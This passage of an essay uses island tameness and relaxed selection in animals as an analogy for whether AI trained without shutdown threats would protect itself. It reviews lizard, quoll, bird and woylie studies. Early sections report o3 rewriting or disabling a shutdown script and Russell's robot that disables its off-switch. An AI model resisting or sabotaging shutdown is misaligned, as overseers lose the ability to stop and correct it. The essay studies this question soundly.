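# Relaxed selection and the loss of antipredator behavior as an analogy for self-protection in trained AI systems

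## What is being compared, and why?

Animals on islands without predators are often strikingly tame. Biologists explain much of this by relaxed selection: when nothing hunts a population, its bolder members survive as well as its nervous ones, and over the generations the nervousness can fade. The observation invites a thought about artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI systems go through training in which nobody ever tries to switch them off. Perhaps such a system would do no more to prevent its own shutdown than an island bird does to avoid a visitor. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

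1. Threats maintain defences. Animals stay wary because predators remove the ones that are not.
2. Without threats, defences decay or never form.
3. The training of some AI systems contains no threats to the system.
4. Such training should therefore yield a system that does not protect itself.

If this argument were sound, it would be good news, since people need to be able to stop, correct and replace the systems they build. The premise that threats maintain defences is standard evolutionary biology. Defences often fade without threats, but not always, and whether a given training run contains threats depends on what counts as a threat. The argument's weakest point is its unlisted assumption that only a history of threats could make a system protect itself.

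### Wariness and its loss

In biology, selection is the process by which heritable traits that help an animal survive and breed become more common. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) uses "relaxed selection" to mean the weakening or removal of a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. For example, selection is relaxed on the eyesight of animals in lightless caves and on mosquitoes' resistance to an insecticide that people have stopped spraying.

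Removing one source of selection leaves the others in place. Some plants have chemical defences so general that they still work against new herbivores after the plants have left the old ones behind. Lahti and colleagues therefore caution that when a strong source of selection disappears, "no clear prediction emerges" until someone has worked out which other pressures, disadvantages and genetic links still affect the trait. This caution from biologists already seriously qualifies the inference.

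Antipredator behavior is anything an animal does to avoid capture, such as vigilance, fleeing, hiding or keeping away from a predator's scent. One common measure is flight initiation distance (FID), which is how far away an approaching threat is when the animal starts to flee. If a lizard bolts when a person walking towards it is three metres away, its FID on that occasion is three metres. Scientific American's *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat* summarises the finding that island lizards are less skittish than their mainland relatives.

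Island tameness is biologists' term for this reduced wariness in animals on islands with few or no predators. EPFL's encyclopedia entry *Island tameness* gives the Hawaiian goose as its example. The goose remains wary of hawks, because the Hawaiian hawk is its main predator, but not of mammals. So even a famously tame animal may lack only the defences it never needed in its surroundings.

### What training does

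Most current AI systems are neural networks: mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, the weights, that turn an input such as a passage of text into an output such as the next word. To train one, engineers choose a measure of error, L. For each weight w they compute how much L would change if w rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w. They then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

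w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Each adjustment is called a gradient step, and gradient-based training is a very long series of these steps.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first pretrained to predict missing or subsequent words in human-written texts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains that training strengthens the connections that produced a prediction if it resembles the real continuation of the text, and weakens them otherwise. The weights come to encode the statistical regularities of human language, along with much of what people know and value.

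In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward. Gradient steps then make the actions that led to high reward more probable and the others less probable. An episode is one complete run, such as one game or one coding task. Developers of language models usually add a reinforcement learning stage after pretraining, with rewards that reflect human judgements of the model's answers. Small game-playing agents may learn by reinforcement alone.

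Heylighen, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, treats reinforcement learning as a faster form of evolution's trial and error, in which successful responses persist and unsuccessful ones disappear. But a careless bird dies, whereas a network that does badly in an episode is adjusted slightly and starts the next one. Even a training run full of failures therefore need not contain anything like a predator.

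An interruption is any event that stops an AI system before it finishes its task, including shutdown. Training is threat-free when no episode contains an interruption that the system could both foresee and influence. Episodes often end early because a clock runs out or a server crashes. But if the system has no sign that the interruption is coming, or no action that would prevent it, then no response to the danger earns more reward than any other, so the gradient steps don't favour any response.

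The definition covers episodes but not text, which is a large omission for a language model. Even if nothing in its pretraining text endangers the network, that text includes a great deal about danger, such as the story of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of its crew when they plan to disconnect it.

### Behavior without a motive

A biologist can measure a lizard's flight initiation distance (FID) without settling what the lizard feels. Self-protection in an AI system is best defined the same way, as behavior that makes the system's own shutdown, replacement or modification less likely, whatever produces it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote or disabled a script that was about to shut it down. This counts as self-protection whether the cause was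 some wish to continue, a habit of removing obstacles to solving a maths problem, or an imitation of science fiction.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the same distinction when he calls an AI "selfish". He uses the word to describe the system's behavior, without making any claim about conscious intent.

Much of the argument about AI and survival confuses self-protective behavior with an inner drive to survive. Heylighen holds that an AI system has no inner drive towards self-maintenance, because it does not produce its own components or depend on a precarious metabolism; if the electricity failed, it would stop. He may be right, but a system without that drive could still edit a shutdown script, and o3 has edited one. Chin warns against the opposite error of inferring the drive from the behavior, because the tests do not demonstrate a survival drive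 comparable to an animal's.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that people who imagine machines fearing death are projecting their own evolved fear onto their tools. Yet in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, he grants that a model can slip into role-play that works just like deception, and that this is reason enough to deny today's AI agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. Behavior is the first concern for someone who has to switch a system off, and the motive becomes important later, when they need to work out how far the behavior will generalise and how to get rid of it.

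### The rival expectation

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying in operation. Stephen Omohundro set out the reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the thesis. Its core argument is that a system makes no further progress towards almost any goal once someone switches it off. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the strong version, in which a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive, even if nobody gives it survival as a goal. Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. Either way, the thesis does not require a history of threats.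 An agent could reason its way to avoiding an off-switch it first encountered after training, whereas an island bird cannot reason its way to avoiding a cat.

### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

The best-known argument similar to the island inference appears in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it does not supply the goal. In their account, intelligence emerged in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and those aims are embedded in the nervous system as instincts. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They conclude that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled",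 so people can use the intelligence for whatever goals they choose.

The article supports its argument with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans, which are largely solitary, do not seek dominance either. These examples are decent evidence that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate others. But the article treats the survival instinct as the source of that drive, and the examples are not evidence about survival, since an orangutan with no interest in rank still avoids falling out of trees.

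Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, objected at once in a public Facebook exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and a button disables the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, even though the design includes no survival instinct.

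LeCun answered that the robot's self-preservation would vanish once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody competent would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador said that attacking humans would be risky for the robot, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore the risk would have endless alternatives to attacking, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off-switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people are trying to avoid.

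In their replies, neither LeCun nor Zador defends the claim that a machine without an evolutionary past would have no tendency to protect itself. LeCun's first answer leaves room for the tendency for as long as the task lasts, and Zador's forcefield is a very thorough form of self-protection. LeCun made a better point later in the thread. He said that the AI systems of the day optimised an objective in training and then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they had no way to depart from what they had learned. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, but it fits much less well now that developers give language models a goal, tools and a multi-step task.

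Hendrycks disputes the premise that AI has escaped natural selection. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. This meets the standard minimal conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks expects selfish behavior to result. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but reject his conclusion. They argue that domestication is a better parallel because humans decide which systems get built and released, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. They add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs.

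Searches of the web and of preprints found nobody who argues from island tameness to AI systems that accept shutdown, so the comparison seems to be unpublished. The closest published parallel is domestication. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) draws an analogy with antipredator behavior, but the analogy concerns models that behave differently under evaluation.

The island version of the argument has one advantage over Zador and LeCun's. Their version depends on AI never having undergone the relevant kind of selection, so it is open to the objection that training is selection. With the island version, one can accept this objection and ask what the training selected for.

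### Three ways to lack a defence

The phrase "decay or never form" in the second premise combines situations that have little in common, and it omits active selection against a defence.

A trait may be absent because it never formed. A small network that starts from random weights and learns a game in threat-free episodes has no self-protection to lose, and Zador and LeCun's argument fits this case best. Tame island animals offer little evidence about it because they generally descend from ancestors that had defenses. The nearest biological parallel is a behavior that fails to develop within an animal's lifetime. Lahti and colleagues cite moose that grew up where people had exterminated the predators. These moose are less vigilant than others, but they still have the capacity for vigilance, since mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become vigilant.

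A trait may instead be an inheritance that nothing maintains any longer. This is the case that truly matches island animals, and language models belong here, with pretraining on human text corresponding to mainland ancestry. Ground squirrels around Lake Tahoe, where there are no predatory snakes, still recognise rattlesnakes and throw sand at them after an estimated 70,000 years of relaxed selection. When losing a trait is neither harmful nor beneficial, Lahti and colleagues expect the trait to decay slowly as mutations accumulate.

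Selection may instead work against the trait. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide through an altered enzyme that works less well in the nervous system, so they tend to do worse than ordinary mosquitoes once the spraying stops. Disadvantages like this are common. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that looked for a role of selection in the loss of a trait found one. Some of the loss that seems to result from a missing threat therefore results from the trait's continuing disadvantages. For example, a lizard that runs from every shadow loses feeding time whether or not anything is hunting it. A trained network differs because a response that no training episode triggers does not reduce its reward.

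Developers can deliberately penalize self-protection. LeCun's safeguards in the objective would do this, and so would Boudry's suggested clause, which sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. But a penalty for resistance can only take effect in an episode where somebody tries to stop the system, and a training run that includes such episodes is no longer threat-free.

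## How much wariness do animals lose on islands without predators?

Charles Darwin's 1839 account of the voyage of the *Beagle* describes animals on remote oceanic islands, including the marine iguanas of the Galápagos, that let people walk right up to them. According to Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness: living on islands reduces flight initiation distance*, Darwin believed that escape behavior had dwindled on such islands because predators were rare or absent. Later naturalists also reported tame animals, but for well over a century almost nobody measured it. Travellers' stories are a poor guide to how common tameness is, because travellers tend to write about the animals they could approach and leave out the ones that fled.

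Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2010), in a review also titled *Island Tameness*, go back as far as E. W. Shallenberger's 1970 doctoral thesis on chuckwallas, large desert lizards that live around the Gulf of California. One island species allowed a very close approach on its feeding grounds but was wary near its refuges. Another seemed to flee at the same distance as its mainland relative. The reviewers suspect that Shallenberger treated repeated observations as independent.

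In 1994, Stone, Snell and Snell compared lava lizards on three pairs of neighbouring Galápagos islands, one with feral cats and one without. In every pair, the lizards that lived with cats fled sooner. Average flight initiation distance ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 metres on islets without cats and from 0.7 to 1.6 metres on islands with them. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado regard this as the first quantitative evidence that lizards on remote islands without major predators had evolved tameness.

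### Sixty-six lizards

A comparison of two islands can't show whether tameness is a general pattern, so Cooper, Pyron and Garland collected published flight initiation distances (FIDs) for 66 kinds of lizard, 25 from islands and 41 from mainlands. In every study they accepted, a researcher acted as the predator by walking steadily towards the lizard at 0.4 to 1.2 metres per second.

In their data, island species flee when a person is 2.0 metres away on average, and mainland species at 3.8 metres, before any correction for body size. Much of that gap comes from two mainland species, a chuckwalla that flees at 18.9 metres and an iguana that flees at 14.7. Without them the mainland average drops to 3.1 metres. The chuckwalla figure is also doubtful. It comes from Shallenberger's thesis, which Cooper and Pérez-Mellado had earlier taken to show roughly equal distances for the mainland chuckwalla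 and one island species, yet the 2014 data list that island species at only 4.5 metres. Medians are less affected by such extreme values. They are 1.7 metres for island species and 2.5 for mainland ones, so a person can get about a third closer to a typical island lizard.

Some of this difference could have nothing to do with islands. Bigger lizards flee sooner, perhaps because a large predator notices them more easily, and lizards of all sizes flee sooner from a faster approach. Cooper, Pyron and Garland therefore used multiple regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while allowing for the others:

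log(FID) = a + b₁ log(body length) + b₂ log(approach speed) + b₃ log(distance to mainland + 0.5)

The 0.5 is there because mainland species have a distance of zero, and zero has no logarithm. The logarithms also keep a few extreme species from dominating the result. The researchers found that b₃ was negative, which means lizards farther from the mainland let people come closer. Chance alone would produce so strong a relationship less than once in ten thousand tries.

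The paper's test statistics imply that distance from the mainland accounts for about 23% of the variation in FID that body size and approach speed leave unexplained. The equivalent figures are about 31% for body size and 18% for approach speed. Together, the three factors explain 43% of the variation across all the lizards and 65% among the island species alone. Island species still had clearly shorter FIDs when a simple island-or-mainland label replaced distance in the analysis. The paper reports no slopes, so it does not give the loss in centimetres per kilometre of sea.

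Island area was less informative. Larger islands tend to hold more kinds of predator, so wariness should increase with area. It did when the regression included every species, but each mainland species was entered with the area of a whole continent and a distance of zero. This made area and distance so closely correlated (0.96) that the regression couldn't separate their effects. Among the island species alone, where the two were less closely correlated, distance still had a strong effect and area had none. Cooper, Pyron and Garland don't rule out an effect of area. Twenty-five species is a small sample, and they point out that people have brought predators to the Galápagos and the Caribbean, which may have disturbed an older pattern.

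If a few naturally calm lineages happened to be good at colonising islands, island lizards would look tame without having lost any wariness. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis accounting for how the 66 lizard species are related. The versions that ignored ancestry fitted the data much better, which they took to mean that local conditions matter more than ancestry in determining how soon a lizard flees. But ancestry could still be part of the explanation, because 13 of the 25 island species are Caribbean anoles and the sample contains no mainland anoles to compare them with. Those anoles also live on Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, which are big islands with plenty of predators. The study is therefore good evidence that island lizards are tamer than mainland lizards, but weaker evidence about what happens when predators disappear. The researchers acknowledge that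 they have no direct evidence that reduced predation is the cause.

### One species on 37 islands

Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii*, came closer to identifying the cause by studying a single species, the Aegean wall lizard, and finding out which predators each population lives with. The Cyclades, a group of Greek islands, are mostly the high ground of a larger landmass that the sea flooded after the last ice age. The rising water cut off one lizard population after another, each with some of the original predators. The researchers could work out when most of the islands had separated from the depth of the seabed between them.

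They sorted the predators into six groups: rats, sand boas, vipers, other snakes, birds of prey, and cats and stone martens together. Brock then walked up to 913 lizards on 37 islands and at one mainland site near Athens, always in the same clothes and at the same pace.

Averaged by site, lizards fled at about 1.5 metres on the eight islets without predators and about 2.4 metres at the five sites with all six kinds of predator. So the lizards on predator-free islets had lost a little over a third of their flight distance. The islets varied a good deal, though. Lizards on Chtenia let Brock come within a metre. Those on Mikri Vigla, where Brock could test only seven, fled at 2.6 metres, farther than the lizards near Athens.

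Flight initiation distance rose with the number of kinds of predator (a correlation of 0.62). Lizards fled from 60 centimetres farther away where cats or martens were present, and from 40 centimetres farther away where birds of prey were. Snakes and rats had small effects. The researchers reason that cats and hawks cover the last stretch at speed, so a lizard gains a lot by fleeing early, whereas a viper lies in wait and strikes from close by.

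To test for an effect of time, they chose 17 islets that had split directly from a large island with many kinds of predators, so they could be confident about which predators the lizards' ancestors had faced. FID fell with the length of isolation, even after they allowed for the predators still present. The reduction was 8 to 61 centimetres in populations isolated for up to a thousand years, and 15 to 176 centimetres in those isolated for thousands of years. The trend is fragile, because the correlation is only −0.48 and the researchers acknowledge that two extreme cases drive it: Mando, which had been an island for four years, and Chtenia, for about 450,000. Lizards can also stay wary after long isolation if predators remain. Amorgos has been an island for about 200,000 years but still has five of the six kinds of predators, and its lizards flee at 2.4 metres.

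Tail-shedding gave a different result. When a predator seizes an Aegean wall lizard, the lizard can snap off its tail, which thrashes while the lizard escapes. The lizard loses the fat stored in the tail and uses energy to regrow it. In the laboratory, the researchers closed a pair of calipers on each lizard's tail for 15 seconds and noted whether the tail came off. About half of the lizards from sites with all six kinds of predator shed their tails, but none of the six tested from Chtenia did. The rate rose steadily with the number of kinds of predator now present (a correlation of 0.83). The length of isolation did not improve the prediction, although that test included only 12 islets.

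In the wild, the pattern was nearly the reverse. On predator-free islets, 85% of lizards had lost a tail, against 67% on islands with predators. Brock and colleagues suspect that lizards, especially males, bite off one another's tails in fights on these crowded islets. Lizards there may also live longer and so have more time to lose a tail. Anyone who used missing tails to estimate predation would have wrongly ranked these islets as more dangerous than the islands with predators.

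Ten years later, some of the same researchers measured how fast the species runs. In *What Need for Speed?*, Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues (2025) startled 526 lizards from 21 islands and the site near Athens with a clap and a brush, filmed them running on a racetrack, and kept the fastest of each animal's three runs. Lizards from places with cats or martens ran 32% faster than those from islands with no predators, and lizards that lived with only other kinds of predator fell in between. Lizards from older islands were slower, but here too the length of isolation explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for which predators were present. They think old islands have slow lizards mainly because those islands have lost more of their predators.

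The comparison includes only three predator-free islands, and lizards on one of these ran no slower than those on four of the islands with predators. Speed also depends on muscle, so a slow lizard may still be wary. Semegen and colleagues also raise the possibility that small populations on old islands run poorly because they are inbred.

In this one species, flight distance may go on shrinking for thousands of years, while tail-shedding and speed seem to depend on the predators present today. This complicates the second step of the inference, which treats "defences" as a single thing that fades. An animal that looks tame when a researcher walks towards it may still have several defences that the researcher would never see.

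### Birds and mammals

There is much less evidence for animals other than lizards. The broadest bird study that Cooper and Pérez-Mellado describe is Guy Beauchamp's *Reduced flocking by birds on islands with relaxed predation* (2004). Flocking is a defence because a group spots a hawk sooner than a lone bird does. Beauchamp compared the flock sizes of 46 species on 22 islands with few predators to those of their closest relatives on the nearby mainland. He found no difference in 35 species, about three-quarters of the total. In ten of the other 11, the island birds formed smaller flocks, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance. Birds also flock to find food, so a smaller flock isn't always a sign of less fear.

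The loss was more drastic in New Zealand, where some birds lost the ability to fly. The country has, or had, 15 flightless bird species found nowhere else whose close relatives elsewhere can fly. A bird that can't fly has lost a means of escape, however alert it is.

Among mammals, most of the measurements are of kangaroos and wallabies, and Daniel Blumstein and Janice Daniel made many of them. Tammar wallabies on islands have a flight initiation distance (FID) about a third as long as that of mainland tammars, a larger loss than in most of the lizards. *The loss of anti-predator behaviour following isolation on islands* (Blumstein and Daniel, 2005) compares several species of kangaroo and wallaby and accounts for their family tree. According to Cooper, Pyron and Garland, it found no relationship between FID and living on an island. Vigilance changed more clearly. Wallabies in a large group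 normally spend less time looking around because others are also watching, and this adjustment was weaker on islands with few or no predators.

Some island mammals have lost little or no detectable wariness. Vancouver Island has plenty of predators, and its marmots do not have significantly shorter flight initiation distances (FIDs) than their mainland relatives. Tasmania has a variety of marsupial carnivores, and Blumstein and Daniel (2003) found that pademelons there (small relatives of the wallabies) still changed how they spent their time according to group size. Both cases fit the idea that island animals become tame because they lack predators, not because they live on islands. But these are only two cases, and because the marmots are rare, the lack of a significant difference may only reflect a small sample.

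The research on all these groups has another weakness. According to the review *How to behave when marooned*, few studies of boldness in island animals check whether an individual is consistently bold over time or whether its offspring inherit that boldness. Without those checks, a difference between two populations could reflect inborn temperament, past experience or conditions at the time of the study.

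### Are missing predators the cause?

The predator in this research is nearly always a person walking toward the animal. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado concede that this method could hide responses to particular predators. They defend it by pointing out that animals flee sooner when people approach faster or more directly, and in the other circumstances where theory predicts they should. That is a fair answer to the concern that animals don't treat people as a threat at all. It is a weaker answer to the concern that tameness is selective, as it is in the Hawaiian goose, because a walking researcher measures wariness only of something large that approaches along the ground.

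Tests that use a real predator's traces are rarer than tests in which a person walks toward the animal. Van Damme and Castilla presented viper scent to wall lizards from the Columbretes, small islands off the coast of Spain where vipers have been gone for more than a century, and to their mainland relatives. Both groups flicked their tongues at similar rates to sample the scent, but the island lizards less often shook their feet or vibrated their tails, which these lizards do only when they sense danger.

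The evidence gives little support to a second objection, that tame animals have just got used to people. Cooper, Pyron and Garland excluded populations known to be habituated and studies that approached the same lizard more than once. Brock and colleagues found no link between FID and whether people lived on an island. Habituation would also often bias the comparison the other way, because a lizard on an uninhabited islet has had less chance to get used to people than one beside a mainland footpath. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that animals learn within their own lifetimes that nothing nearby is dangerous, in which case they need not have lost any inherited wariness. Cooper, Pyron and Garland expect that genes have changed but state that they have not studied this. To settle the question, researchers need to follow populations over time or raise animals under controlled conditions.

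If food is scarce on islands, an animal that flees gives up more, so it might sensibly let a threat come closer even if it is no less wary. Cooper, Pyron and Garland reply that an animal loses food by fleeing only when food is in front of it, and that the researchers in their sample did not approach lizards that were eating. The reply is only partly convincing, because a hungry lizard that hides also loses time it could have spent searching for food. The Aegean data are slight evidence against the food explanation, since FID there had no relationship with plant cover or lizard density, which are rough signs of how much food is available to each lizard.

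Most studies compare two or three populations, and measuring hundreds of lizards from two islands still gives only one comparison. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado therefore pooled ten independent pairs of lizard populations with clearly different levels of predation. In all ten pairs, the lizards under less pressure had the shorter FID. If predation made no difference, a result that one-sided would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. The count can't correct for unpublished studies that found no effect, and the reviewers ask for larger comparisons and for experiments that remove predators.

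The most serious rival explanation is that islands share other features besides a lack of predators. Blumstein and Daniel mention founder effects, in which a handful of animals starts an island population and, if they happen to be calm, their descendants may be calm too. Small islands also have smaller populations, more inbreeding and fewer kinds of predator, so the causes are difficult to separate. The second step of the inference about AI assumes that the absence of a threat is what weakens the defence. If small populations or calm founders caused island tameness instead, it would not be evidence about what happens to a system trained without threats.

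The best way around the problem is to compare places that are equally insular. Balearic lizards live on Aire and Rei, two islets off Menorca. The only predators on Aire are kestrels that visit occasionally. Rei has nesting kestrels and rats, and until recently it had cats and dogs. When a person approaches slowly, the lizards on Aire let them come more than twice as close as those on Rei. They then run about a quarter as far, and those that hide come out again in about a ninth of the time. Yet they still flee when a person is around 1.5 metres away, a greater distance than for some mainland species, so much of the defence remains even with so few predators. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado think the occasional kestrel maintains it.

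Wariness can also differ between populations that are not separated by sea. In northern Spain, Diego-Rasilla compared wall lizards at 308 metres above sea level with others of the same species at 1,185 metres, where there are fewer predators. To check the difference in danger, he set out plasticine lizards, and predators attacked 56% of them at the lower site and 24% at the higher one. The real lizards at the lower site fled at more than two and a half times the distance of those at the higher site, and all of them ended their run in a refuge, compared with 19% at the higher site. Temperature and food presumably differ between the two sites as well.

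## Is the loss evolved or learned, and can wariness return?

An island animal may be tame because it inherited less fear than its mainland relatives, or because it inherited just as much fear and never met anything to set it off. Biologists call the second kind of difference plasticity, meaning change in an individual's behavior through experience, without genetic change. Both animals could have the same short flight initiation distance, letting a person get equally close before they fled, but they might behave very differently when a predator arrived. The distinction also affects how reassuring the island inference is about AI. If a life without threats only leaves a defense unused, a system that never protected itself in training might begin to do so the first time somebody tried to switch it off.

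Researchers usually tell evolved loss from learned loss with a common garden experiment. They breed animals from a wary population and from a tame one, raise all the young in the same conditions without predators, and then test them. If the young of wary parents turn out tame, their parents' wariness came from experience. If they turn out wary and the young of tame parents don't, the two populations differ in what they inherit. A mother can also affect her young during pregnancy or by example, so a strict version of the test would raise a second generation in captivity as well.

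### The quolls of Astell Island

Northern quolls are spotted, kitten-sized marsupials. Their numbers on the Australian mainland have collapsed because they eat cane toads, a highly poisonous species that people introduced. In early 2003 the Northern Territory Government moved 45 quolls to Astell Island and 19 to Pobassoo Island, off the northern coast, where no quolls lived. Astell had no toads, dingoes or cats, and the quolls multiplied.

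In 2016 a team that included the biologist Christopher Jolly released some of the Astell quolls in Kakadu National Park on the mainland. According to Mongabay's *Release the cats* (2022), the team had first trained them to avoid cane toads, and the training worked. But dingoes and feral cats killed many of the quolls, and the team soon halted the release, according to Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them*.

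To find out what had gone wrong, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, compared four groups: wild-caught quolls from the mainland, wild-caught quolls from Astell, and the captive-born offspring of each. To reach mealworms in a box, the quolls had to push their snouts through a hole. Yirka (2018), in *Species found to lose fear of predators after 13 generations*, reports that the researchers lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur. Other boxes had no predator scent, so the researchers could distinguish fear of the scent from a poor appetite or a dislike of boxes.

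The mainland quolls recognised the predator scents and avoided them, while the Astell quolls ate the mealworms anyway. In both groups, the captive-born young behaved like the adults. The young mainland quolls evidently did not need to meet a dingo to fear its smell, and growing up in captivity had not erased that fear. The young Astell quolls also grew up in captivity, so the best explanation of their indifference is that they inherited it. A quoll generation takes about a year, so the population lost its aversion within about 13 generations, or 13 years.

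This experiment is much better evidence of an inherited loss than any comparison of wild animals could be, but it covers only one island. The loss is unlikely to have arisen just because the founders happened to be calm. A population that starts from N breeding animals loses, on average, about 1/(2N) of the genetic variation of its source, which is roughly 1% for 45 founders. Even if only ten of them had bred, the loss would have been about 5%, which would not normally remove a fear that mainland quolls generally share. The speed at which wariness disappeared suggests that it was a disadvantage on Astell and did not simply decay. The mothers may still have influenced their offspring's behavior, since the experiment stopped at one captive-born generation.

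The review *How to behave when marooned* lists another common garden experiment, on house mice from Gough Island in the South Atlantic. Their first-generation offspring were bolder and more exploratory than mainland mice, which points to genetic change. But the cause is harder to identify than on Astell. Besides having no predators, the Gough mice live without people, eat seabirds and have an unreliable food supply, and any of these could favour boldness.

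### Caged birds, farm animals and city animals

Birds in the pet trade lose their responses much faster than the quolls did. *Rapid loss of antipredatory behaviour in captive-bred birds* tested 422 parrots and songbirds of 93 species with a model predator. About 94% of the birds from wild-caught species responded, compared with 11% of those from captive-bred species. The gap was nearly as large within species, where 90% of 81 wild-caught birds responded, compared with 10% of 50 birds born in captivity.

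For the comparison within species, the researchers looked for captive-born birds whose parents had come from the wild. Selection could hardly produce so large a change in a single generation, so most of it must come from how the birds grew up. Some of the gap may also reflect the wild-caught birds' experience of capture, which could make them wary of anything unfamiliar. Mainland quolls raised in captivity kept their aversion to predators, whereas most of these birds apparently needed some experience of the wild to respond at all. Whether a loss is evolved or learned can therefore vary between animals and between defences.

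The broadest evidence on speed comes from animals that live near people. Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene*, gathered more than a thousand average measurements of antipredator traits from three settings. Their domesticated animals were ones that people rear for production or breed for particular traits. Their captive animals lived in conditions that people imposed, but nobody was selecting them for anything. The third group had colonised towns and cities. The researchers put all the measurements on a common scale and described the decline with a curve:

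wariness after x generations = y + k × aˣ

Here y is the level at which wariness settles, k is the total amount lost, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Each generation loses the same fraction of the wariness still to be lost, so the biggest drops come first. Domesticated animals reached their lowest level after about 30 generations and city animals after about 90. Wariness also appeared to fall in captive animals, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

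In domesticated animals, the variation between individuals also widened over the first generations and then narrowed. Geffroy and colleagues think that removing predators at first lets both wary and unwary animals survive, and that selection for docile animals later removes the wary ones. When the average stopped falling at around 30 generations, the populations still contained both kinds. On this account, relaxed selection alone mainly makes a population more varied, and making it uniformly tame requires something more.

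Diet and social life also affected the pace. Domesticated herbivores lost wariness faster than omnivores and carnivores, perhaps because an animal that must spend hours eating poor food loses more from each interruption. Solitary domesticated species lost it faster than species that live in groups, whose members may also watch one another for social reasons. In towns, group-living species lost it faster than solitary ones. Most of the urban data came from birds, and the researchers have no firm explanation for the reversal.

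Living with people changes more than an animal's exposure to predators. Farmers breed from docile animals. Bolder individuals may be more likely to move into towns, and animals that get used to people may also become less wary of predators. City animals changed so quickly that Geffroy and colleagues attribute at least part of the change to plasticity. Captivity without deliberate breeding comes closest to a simple absence of predators, but their evidence of a decline is weakest there. Their results are therefore more relevant to Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI development with domestication than to the inference from island tameness.

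### Woylies on both sides of a fence

Australian conservationists now keep many threatened mammals in havens, which are islands or fenced reserves that they clear of predators. One of these mammals is the woylie, a small relative of kangaroos. *Perverse outcomes from fencing fauna* (2023) draws on ten years of records from woylies inside a fenced haven and from a wild population next to it. Woylies inside the fence injured themselves less often by struggling in traps, let people come closer, and were less likely to eject the young from their pouches. When a predator is chasing a mother, ejecting her young can save her life.

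The woylies in the haven also became lighter over the decade, and their legs became shorter relative to their bodies, while those outside did not change. The researchers took this as a sign of selection against large bodies where food is short and there are no predators. But crowding can leave animals hungry, and hungry animals can grow less without any genetic change. All the woylies were living in the conditions they had grown up in, so the comparison can't separate inheritance from experience, which the quoll experiment could.

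*The quick and the dead* (2025) comes much closer to answering the question. Researchers took woylies from a haven and from a wild population, measured how agitated each one was, moved them all to a site with a low density of introduced predators, and later measured the survivors again. Measuring the same animals twice makes it possible to distinguish changes within individuals from the effect of selective deaths. If predators kill the calmer animals, the average survivor will be more agitated than the average woylie released, even if no woylie has learned anything.

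The haven woylies were calmer at the start. By the end, those still alive had become more agitated, approaching the level of the wild woylies. So they had kept the capacity for this response and regained the response through experience. But fewer of them survived than of the wild woylies, although the losses include any that left the site. The researchers infer that the two groups still differed in other traits that experience did not restore, so both explanations of tameness applied to these animals.

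Researchers who measured the woylies only inside the haven would have missed their ability to become wary again. Developers could make a similar mistake with an AI system if they tested it only in conditions as undisturbed as its training.

The moose mothers that quickly became vigilant after losing calves to wolves are a simpler case of recovery by learning. They could learn because they survived the attack. An animal that dies in its first encounter with a predator learns nothing, so any wariness its population gains has to come from its other members.

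### When a new predator arrives

In another experiment, researchers released 54 predatory quolls on Indian Island, off Australia's Northern Territory, in May 2017. The island's melomys, a native rodent, had no experience of quolls. Jolly, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Trophic cascade driven by behavioural fine-tuning as naïve prey rapidly adjust*, tracked melomys in places with and without quolls. Survival fell where the quolls lived, and within months the melomys there were shyer.

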